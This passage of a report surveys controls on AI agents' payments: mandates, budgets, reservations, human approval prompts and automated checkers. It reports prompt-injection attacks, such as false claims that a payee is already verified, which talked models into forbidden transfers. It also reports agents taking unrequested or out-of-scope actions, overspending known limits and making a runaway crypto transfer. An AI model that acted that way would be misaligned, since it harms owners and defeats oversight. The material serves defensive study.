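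An Ant executive said that an agent registered with Ant would not have to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. This would save a startup two sets of paperwork and might help the networks recognise a dishonest company that returned with a renamed agent. But each network will keep its own checks and make its own decisions, so Visa could still refuse an agent that Mastercard accepts.

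The announcement doesn't specify what an agent must do to pass the checks or name any bank that has adopted them. The networks are leading this work, although their systems could send the results to banks. EMVCo may later develop its own know-your-agent standard and a marker showing that an agent took part in a card payment. Until card payments routinely carry such a marker, some issuers will have to infer from behaviour that an agent is involved, as Amazon did with Comet.

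These checks have the same weakness against prompt injection as other IDs. Monitoring might reveal a sudden change in an agent's spending, but a single fraudulent $90 order could look normal.

Identifying an agent also doesn't ensure that a company uses it well. Gordon quotes Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, who says he has never seen an agent's technology cause a bad outcome. In his experience, the problems come from a firm's processes, compliance and controls.

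### Staged approval in a company

A company can use a mandate to decide which payments an agent may make alone and which need approval from one or more people. ChainIT, which sells authorisation software, describes such a system in *Provable Authority*. The system requires human sign-off for a new payee, a changed destination account, a larger amount or an irreversible payment method.

Suppose a company adopts the limits in ChainIT's papers ($5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month) and requires a second approver for very large payments to new suppliers.

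| Proposed payment | Already spent this month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $4,200 to a regular supplier | $12,000 | The agent pays alone |
| $4,200 to a regular supplier | $22,000 | The agent can't pay alone, because the total would reach $26,200 |
| $4,200 to a new supplier | $12,000 | One person must approve |
| $7,000 to a regular supplier | $12,000 | One person must approve |
| $50,000 to a new supplier | $12,000 | Two people must approve |

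As with dynamic linking, each approval covers one exact payment, so the payment fails if a fraudster changes the account number after the second approver signs. Companies also need this protection when people make the payments because, as ChainIT points out, the file a company later sends to the bank can differ from the payment two managers approved on screen.

When the agent pays, the system also checks whether its authority is still valid. If the manager who granted that authority loses her own on Monday and the company updates its records, the agent can't use the mandate on Tuesday.

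AP2 could express some of these rules. The company could sign a mandate with a $5,000 maximum per payment, a list of regular suppliers and a $25,000 budget. AP2's budget doesn't reset each month, so the company would have to sign a new mandate every month with new dates.

The second approver is harder to include, because version 0.2 has no condition for one. The company could define its own condition, but a wallet that didn't recognise it would have to reject the mandate. Alternatively, the company could collect both approvals internally before its software signs a closed mandate for the $50,000. The supplier and the bank would see one valid signature and have to trust that two people had approved.

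In ChainIT's design, the agent can propose a payment but never holds the company's account credentials. Once a payment has the necessary approvals, the system issues a single-use permission for that payment only. These controls cover only payments that go through the system, so if an employee also gives the agent a company card number, the agent can pay a new supplier without either approver seeing it.

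## An experiment on where a spending limit is enforced

ChainIT's system checks each payment in software the agent can't change. A company could instead instruct the agent to follow rules such as "pay only these three suppliers, and never more than $2,500 at a time". In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) compared the two approaches by replaying thousands of attempts to talk a payment agent into breaking its rules.

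Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the kind of check that the experiment tested. From March to August 2026, Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people chatted with an AI agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it pay someone its policy didn't allow. The payments were simulated, but the contest had $6,500 in real prizes. It produced 4,371 usable attacks.

Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 AI models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most attacks ran in two forms, one with only the attacker's last message and one with all of the attacker's messages in order. Uchibeke also tested two designs. In one, every transfer the model requested went through, so only the model's judgement protected the money. In the other, a program with no AI model in it checked each requested transfer against the policy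 and blocked any that broke a rule. The two designs were otherwise the same.

The contest had five levels, each with its own policy, and Uchibeke replayed each attack at its original level.

| Level | Maximum payment | Allowed recipients | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | None listed |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three approved recipients | None listed |
| 3 | $500 | One approved recipient | Daily cap |
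| 4 | $1,000 | One approved recipient | Caps, an audit code and protection against duplicate payments |
| 5 | No payments | Nobody | None needed |

### What the separate check changed

Levels 2 to 4 provide the most useful comparison, because their policies allow some recipients and forbid others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
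| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |

Some models had fewer runs with the check, but this doesn't explain the difference. In 68,970 pairs of runs matched by model, attack and form of replay, the models paid forbidden recipients 105 times without the check and never with it.

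The models requested payments in about 37% of runs under both designs, so the check didn't make them more careful. The check reached zero while allowing 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested at these levels. Of the 187 it blocked, 148 were to forbidden recipients.

A failure rate of 0.18% is about one in 550, so 10,000 similar attacks might produce 18 forbidden payments. But someone who finds a method that works can keep using it. All 140 successes came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels, and one session accounted for 67.

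In most of the successful attacks, the attacker pretended that the bank's system had already verified the recipient. These attacks accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments and worked on seven of the 14 models. A model reads its instructions, tool results and the attacker's messages as text, and it can mistake one for another. The separate check looks up the recipient on the approved list without using the conversation, so a false claim of approval doesn't affect it.

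At Level 5, the instructions told the model to call the payment tool and that a guard would stop the payment. In the runs without a check, no guard existed, and 5,362 of 22,320 runs (24%) ended in a payment. This is weak evidence of how easily attackers can persuade a model, because the instructions had already told it to try. It does show that telling an agent about a safeguard is dangerous when someone has forgotten to switch it on. With the check, no Level 5 payment went through, although models often tried again after a refusal.

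Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4, and no single attack worked on more than five models. A company might therefore consider choosing a better model instead of using the check. Uchibeke replies that those five models still requested payments about as often as the others, and that attackers with more at stake than a $6,500 prize pool might do better. A company that relied on the model would also have to test it again after every update, whereas the check took a median of only 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's earlier measurements.

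### What the benchmark leaves untested

The experiment provides much better evidence about recipients than about amounts. At Levels 2 to 4, Uchibeke counted a failure only when money reached a forbidden recipient, so a $900 payment to the approved recipient under a $500 limit wouldn't be among the 140. The check blocked only 13 transfers for breaking a limit. It would probably work for amounts too, because software can compare an amount with a limit as easily as it can look up a recipient. But the results don't show how often models exceed a spending limit when nothing stops them.

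Every run contained an attack, so the benchmark also doesn't measure how often the check would block an honest customer's payment. It covers one payment tool in one simulated bank, with a single run for each combination, and it doesn't test agents that delegate to other agents. The observed failure rate of zero is also uncertain. Because attacks from the same session resemble each other, Uchibeke estimates only that the true rate is probably below 0.38% of sessions.

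Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the benchmark, and APort benefits from the result. But the main count comes from the recorded transfers, not anyone's opinion, and Uchibeke released the data and scoring code so that others can repeat the calculation.

A separate check can also contain mistakes. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that gives agents budgets and lets them pass part of a budget to other agents. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative amount. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both errors.

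### How valid payments can break a budget

A check on each payment doesn't necessarily limit the total, because a large payment can be split into smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues add that several agents can each obey their own rules while together exceeding what their owner intended. Another survey, *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), warns that the most damaging attacks often build up through small, plausible steps. It calls for monitoring over days or weeks and finds that existing benchmarks rarely test for this kind of harm.

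An agent can waste money by paying twice for the same thing, even when its total spending stays within the budget. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller demanded a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the demands it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

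In one task with a budget of $0.024, Sonnet paid twice for the same company filing and spent $0.013 in total. Opus refused the repeat charge, bought the filing from another seller and spent $0.022. Both stayed within the budget, and Sonnet spent less despite its mistake, so no cap would have caught it. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts before each payment. They work for BlockRun, whose service connected the agents to the AI models.

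Timing causes a different problem. If two agents share a budget with $300 left, both can check the balance and spend $300 before either purchase changes it, for a total of $600. Khan (2026) reproduced this error in *Token Budgets* with agents that shared a simple counter, and they overspent in all 30 trials. When Khan added a lock, which made each agent wait until the previous one had updated the counter, they overspent in none.

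Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding budgets or running up unexpected bills, mostly for using AI models. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for projects with such complaints, so the reports show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

Agents may also overspend a shared budget when they can see the total. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a limit of 20 commands for a programming task. The agents had to share the commands as they would share a budget of money.

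| How the team learned about the limit | Runs that exceeded it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 5 of 5 |
| Agents could see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |

Five runs per design is a small sample, and all the agents used the same model. Still, both this experiment and APort Vault showed that giving a model correct information about a limit doesn't enforce it. Heng also tried dividing the budget among the agents in advance. This prevented overspending too, but an agent that runs out can't use what another has left.

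### Reserving the money before work starts

The payment system in *Provable Compliance* reserves money before an agent spends it, which prevents two agents from spending the same money. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, the software reserves the maximum cost of an action and records the actual cost afterward.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to travel bookings. Its payment service has to claim an allowance for each task before work on it starts. Each claim is a single indivisible step, so no two tasks can claim the same money. If a trip has a budget of $500, and a flight agent and a hotel agent each ask for $300, the service can't grant both requests in full.

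| What happens | With a simple check | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The flight agent asks for $300 | The system sees $500 and approves | The system sets aside $300, leaving $200 |
| The hotel agent asks for $300 at the same time | The system still sees $500 and approves | The system refuses, because only $200 is left |
| Most the agents can spend | $600 | $300 |

The hotel agent could still ask for an allowance of $200, which would bring the total to exactly $500.

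The system also has to decide when to release a reservation. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how releasing it too early can cause overspending. Suppose an owner permits two payments, one by Anna's agent and one by Ben's. Ben's agent makes its payment. Anna's agent sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. After a few minutes the system assumes that Anna's payment failed and gives the remaining permission to Ben's agent, which makes a second payment. Anna's payment then goes through, so the agents have made three payments instead of two.

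Zhu and Wang would therefore keep the money reserved until the system has proof of what happened, however long that takes. Some of the budget may then remain unavailable, perhaps permanently, even though nobody has spent it. TrustBound works similarly. If the owner stops a task after it has claimed $300, the $300 stays reserved because a payment may already be on its way. The service can't yet release the unspent part automatically.

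A system can enforce reservations through an existing payment company by using single-use virtual cards. In a design from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the system adds up the limits of all payment instructions it has issued, including any fees, and keeps the total within the budget. With a $500 budget, it could issue one card with a $300 limit and another with a $200 limit, but it couldn't then issue a third, even if the agent hadn't used either card.

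### What TrustBound proves

The mathematical proof in TrustBound concerns a different problem from the $300 reservation. Suppose the hotel agent requests a $200 payment, no reply arrives, and the business pauses the agent. The payment may still go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through. The business needs to know which payments happened and whether any more can follow. Nandi and colleagues propose these steps:

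1. The payment service records every payment in a journal before giving it permission to proceed.
2. When the business wants to close the trip's accounts, the service stops accepting new payments.
3. The service waits until each recorded payment has either finished or become impossible.
4. It uses the payment provider's reports to establish which payments happened.

They proved that these steps prevent further payments and produce a complete list of past ones, and they checked the proof with a program called Lean. They also proved that step 2 isn't enough by itself, because a payment that already has permission can still go through. Such a payment can also go through after an owner switches off an agent or cancels its credential.

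The proof assumes that every payment passes through the service. A separate company card would bypass the service, and it would bypass ChainIT's controls too. The proof also assumes that the payment provider reports truthfully and that a cancelled payment can't become active again. It doesn't cover refunds, partial charges, total amounts or the use of several providers at once. It doesn't cover the allowances either, so the evidence that two agents can't claim the same $300 comes from ordinary software tests.

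The proof also applies only to a simplified model of the service, so the working program could still contain errors. Nandi and colleagues tested that program with a simulated payment provider. In an early round, two parts of the program read the same payment at different times, and the older answer arrived last. The service treated the two answers as a contradiction and could never close the accounts. After a correction, the service behaved as expected in all 96 tests with several parts running at once, including 18 in which it kept the accounts open because a payment was still pending.

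### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

An agent called Lobstar Wilde made a far more expensive mistake in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million, according to the news site ForkLog. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. A user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying his uncle needed medical treatment. The agent sent him all its Lobstar tokens.

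*AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reported that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended and valued them at about $250,000. At that value, the intended gift would have been worth about $250. *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) put the value at $441,000 and reported that a crash had erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance, so the agent mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase. Both reports describe the transfer as a mistake, but its cause and value are uncertain.

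Several limits could have stopped it, provided that the wallet's software enforced them.

| Control | Would it have stopped the transfer? |
|---|---|
| Human sign-off above $1,000 | Yes, if it counted the value of every token and the person noticed the amount |
| A cap of $5,000 a week | Yes, if it counted the value of every token |
| A cap on SOL alone | No, because the agent sent a different token |
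| A list of approved recipients | Yes, unless the owner had added this user |
| A dollar limit in the agent's instructions | Probably not, if the agent thought it was sending a small amount |
| An agent ID | No, because everyone already knew which agent it was |

A reservation would have added little, because the agent lost the money in one transfer. A dollar limit would have been harder to set, because strangers had only just created the token and the price of a new token can change within minutes. The two reports valued the same tokens at $250,000 and $441,000. The wallet could instead require approval for any transfer of more than 1% of the agent's holdings of a token. The intended gift was about 0.1% of the agent's Lobstar tokens, so it would have gone through, but the actual transfer would have needed Pash's approval.

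## How people answer permission prompts in Claude Code

A request for approval would have stopped the Lobstar transfer only if Pash had read it before answering. Some of the best evidence on how carefully people read such requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, it normally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Few of these requests involve money, but answering one is much like deciding whether to approve an agent's payment.

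In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic didn't publish the number of prompts behind either figure, so the increase may not mean that users became less careful.

Many users had also turned off some or all prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Commands that run this way produce no prompts, so the 97% figure does not include them.

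As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often and also interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) followed users who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

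### Careless users or safe requests?

The approval rate doesn't show whether users approve 97% of requests because they don't read them or because nearly all the requests are fine. Suppose users see 1,000 requests and refuse 30. They reviewed perfectly if those 30 were the only dangerous ones, but their review was useless if those 30 were harmless and they approved another 30 that were dangerous. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know which requests were dangerous. Experts could examine a random sample of approved requests, or researchers could plant dangerous requests and measure how often users refuse them.

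Anthropic tested whether people would block dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

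Many of the testers evidently approved without checking. But most real requests are probably harmless, and the two explanations reinforce each other, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

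The 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own work, because the testers had nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Nine found this bias and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most prompts with an automated check.

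Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

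### Unrequested purchases and hidden errors

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. These tasks are closer to shopping than coding is. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were needed for the day's tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

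One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, which was much better than Anthropic's testers did.

Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent asked, and then they usually said yes.

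| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people with rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

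Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already taken precautions. The study can't confirm this, because the designs differed in several ways and Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomising. No real money was at stake either. Still, about a third of the people who reviewed every action approved a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

Longer reviews can fail too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a payment is correct.

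Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the drop resembles the decline in Anthropic's test as harmless prompts accumulated.

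Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

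The effect looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. The pathologists had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have protected them. A company could similarly have whoever ordered the goods enter the expected price before seeing the agent's invoice.

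### What a lower threshold costs

A company that wants careful review has to pay reviewers for their time. Suppose its agents make 2,000 payments a day and 5% exceed the approval threshold. At three minutes each, reviewing those 100 payments takes five hours. If the company lowers the threshold so that 20% of payments exceed it, reviewing the resulting 400 payments takes 20 hours.

Suppose also that 20 of the day's payments are bad, with eight above the higher threshold and 16 above the lower one. The catch rates in this table are assumptions.

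| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold, more staff | Lower threshold, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to review | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Time for each | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Total time | 5 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| Bad payments under review | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Bad payments caught | 6 | 12 | 4 |

With more staff, the lower threshold doubles the number of bad payments caught. With the same staff, reviewers see twice as many bad payments but catch fewer, because they have a quarter of the time to review each payment. They would have to catch at least 37.5% of the bad payments to match the higher threshold.

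The blocking rate in Anthropic's test fell from about 17% to 5%, a larger proportional drop than from 75% to 25%, but that drop came from longer sessions, not from a time limit. Lowering the threshold also reduces the share of bad payments among those under review from 8% to 4%, so reviewers have more reason to expect the next payment to be fine.

Reviewers may not spend even three minutes on each payment. People in Yan's study took eight seconds, and at that pace a reviewer would finish all 100 payments in about 13 minutes. Under the higher threshold, 12 of the 20 bad payments never reach a person, so only an automatic check, such as a cumulative cap or a list of allowed payees, could limit those losses.

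### Designing the request

Asking people fewer, larger questions can reduce the work. An agent could present a week's supplier payments as one plan instead of sending 40 prompts. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans gives some support to this idea. But the people with rules in Yan's study also saw fewer prompts, and they approved more of the actions they should have refused. A reviewer can also miss one bad payment in a plan of 40, so the plan would need to highlight new payees and unusual amounts.

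The facts in the request should also come from a source other than the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in a shopping cart. One participant read in the agent's log that the cart contained three items and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two. For payments, the bank or the merchant can supply the payee and amount, as in the EU's authentication rules and AP2's signed offers.

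People may not use accurate information well. In a later study with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the older display.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An approval screen with a large "Pay" button and a form to fill in for refusals would probably discourage refusals in the same way.

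A second approver could help if both people check independently and make unrelated mistakes. If each catches 75% of bad payments, together they would miss only one in 16. If each catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would still catch only about 25%. But both may accept the same convincing invoice, and the second may assume that the first has checked. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested a second human approver. Since a second review doubles the work, it makes most sense for rare payments, such as the $50,000 transfer to a new supplier in ChainIT's example.

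A delay would give the owner time to cancel a payment, as India's 24-hour notice does for recurring payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared about whether they could undo an agent's action. It is less clear that people made to wait would use the time to look again. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect.

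### Letting software check first

Claude Code now relies mainly on automated screening. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most subscription plans from August 14, 2026, while the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode on every plan. OpenAI introduced a similar system in its coding agent, Codex, in April (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Codex still asks users for permission to operate other apps on their computers, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

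In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic described how its system worked in March:

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. An AI model quickly decides whether to flag each remaining action. Anthropic tuned it to be overcautious.
3. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again more carefully and decides whether to block it.
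4. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops Claude and asks the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the checking model that a bad action was safe. An agent could also persuade people to approve a bad payment if its explanation is the only one they see.

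The careful second look in step 3 reduced false alarms on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The same mistake could happen if a user said "sort out the hotel" and the agent made a nonrefundable booking.

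By August, the checker was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its 1,053 testers. The blogger Willison accepted that this was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that 11% still got through. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 commands the checker allowed, so the checker and testers together would have stopped 89.6%.

An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded attempts by three coding agents to act outside their user's authority. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. Anthropic's test used obviously dangerous commands, whereas most of these actions looked ordinary and broke an unwritten rule. For example, a user might ask an agent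 to delete old experiment files without mentioning that it should delete only her own.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. With the rules, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the bad actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat test without them. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a more capable checking model had not reliably helped.

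When the agents repeated the operations tasks with the rules in their instructions, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, but Heng's agents kept exceeding a limit they knew about. The tasks differed in many ways, including that Heng's limit applied to a running total shared by three agents, while an agent could check each of Yang's rules against a single action.

Ordinary software can already enforce a spending limit, so an AI checker is more useful for conditions that are hard to express as numbers, such as whether a purchase fits the owner's request. It could also choose which payments a person should review. If it picked 20 of the company's 100 large payments, the same five hours would allow 15 minutes for each. The company would still need to review a random sample of the other 80 to find out what the checker missed.

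### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It says people need to be able to intervene when it matters. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often, which suggests that many were still watching. Someone watching a whole task may also notice problems they might miss when approving each action separately, such as an agent making five reasonable purchases when the owner asked for only one.

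The interruption figures are weak evidence that watching catches dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32%). Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Anthropic didn't measure what share of dangerous actions users stopped by watching.

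Payments also leave less time to intervene than most programming work. A programmer can usually undo an edit, and in a sample of 998,481 agent actions, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover a minute later. Knight Capital's staff watched the firm's unwanted positions grow for 45 minutes before they could stop the losses. Watching an agent works better when a cap limits how much it can spend before anyone notices a problem. Users can then reserve approval for large payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live computer systems.

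Both methods depend on people who can recognise a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the skills overseers need, and that current agents give overseers little help in using those skills. They want developers and employers to support critical judgement and counteract the loss of skill. A finance department could have its reviewers process some invoices without an agent, for practice. It could also add a few fake bad payments to the queue each month, with the connection to the bank switched off, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

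## Singapore's guidance for companies that deploy agents

A company has to know which agents it runs, who is responsible for each one and what each may buy before it can test its reviewers with fake payments. Singapore's government published advice on these questions in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), described the advice as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world.

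Singapore's guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms and media regulator. IMDA revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

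### IDs, limits and approvals

IMDA advises companies to give every agent its own ID, which other systems can verify cryptographically. A central system should issue these IDs and keep a register of them with each agent's permissions, so that the company can find agents it no longer needs and cut off their access. The records should also show whether an agent acted on its own or at someone's request. For example, the same agent might reorder soap on its own schedule and buy a projector because a manager asked for one.

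Each agent's ID should be linked to someone accountable, but IMDA accepts a department or a supervising agent as well as a person. A department is a weaker choice than a person because everyone in it may assume that a colleague is watching the agent. A supervising agent can't be held accountable for a mistake, so its own ID has to be linked to a person.

An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. These permissions should normally expire after a set time or session, and the agent shouldn't be able to transfer them. IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. However, an agent can use the same authority much faster than an employee can, so a company also needs a cumulative cap.

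IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over limits written in the agent's instructions, which the agent may "forget" or an attacker may get around. The APort Vault experiment supports this advice, at least for lists of allowed payees.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users may also want their own rules, such as approving any purchase above a certain amount. IMDA lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, so a company that followed this literally would need a person to approve every payment. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and it accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It doesn't recommend an amount, so each company has to choose its own.

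### A hotel's purchasing agent

Suppose a hotel in Singapore uses an agent to reorder towels, soap and cleaning supplies. IMDA doesn't prescribe a form for the register, but the agent's entry might look like this:

| Entry | The hotel's choice |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of housekeeping |
| ID | HK-ORDER-1, with its own login and key |
| Allowed payees | 12 suppliers |
| Approval threshold | S$2,000 per order |
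| Cumulative cap | S$20,000 per month |
| Approver | The finance manager, with a named deputy |
| Log | Every order, refusal and approval, stored where the agent can't change it |
| Expiry | December 31, unless the owner renews it |

On Monday the agent orders 100 towels for S$500. The purchasing system checks the supplier, the amount and the monthly total, then places the order under the agent's ID. If the agent had used the head of housekeeping's login instead, the log would show that she ordered them.

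On Tuesday the agent tries to buy S$2,600 of bed linen, so the system sends the finance manager an approval request. IMDA advises keeping such requests short and making the risk clear. It also recommends refusing the action by default if nobody answers. A refusal could leave the hotel without sheets over a holiday weekend, so the register lists a deputy.

On Wednesday the agent misreads a stock count of 400 towels as 40 and orders 360 more for S$1,800. None of these limits stops the order, because the supplier is on the list, the amount is below the threshold and the monthly total is under the cap. Requiring approval for unusual behaviour could stop it. IMDA's example of such behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the hotel required approval for any order more than twice the usual size, the finance manager would see this one.

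A housekeeper who may spend S$300 asks an agent to buy a S$900 vacuum cleaner. The agent can spend up to S$2,000 without approval, so a system that checks only the agent's ID would allow the purchase. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, the housekeeper's S$300 limit should apply, but the system can enforce it only if it also checks who made the request. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that act for several people with different permissions, and with agents that create sub-agents.

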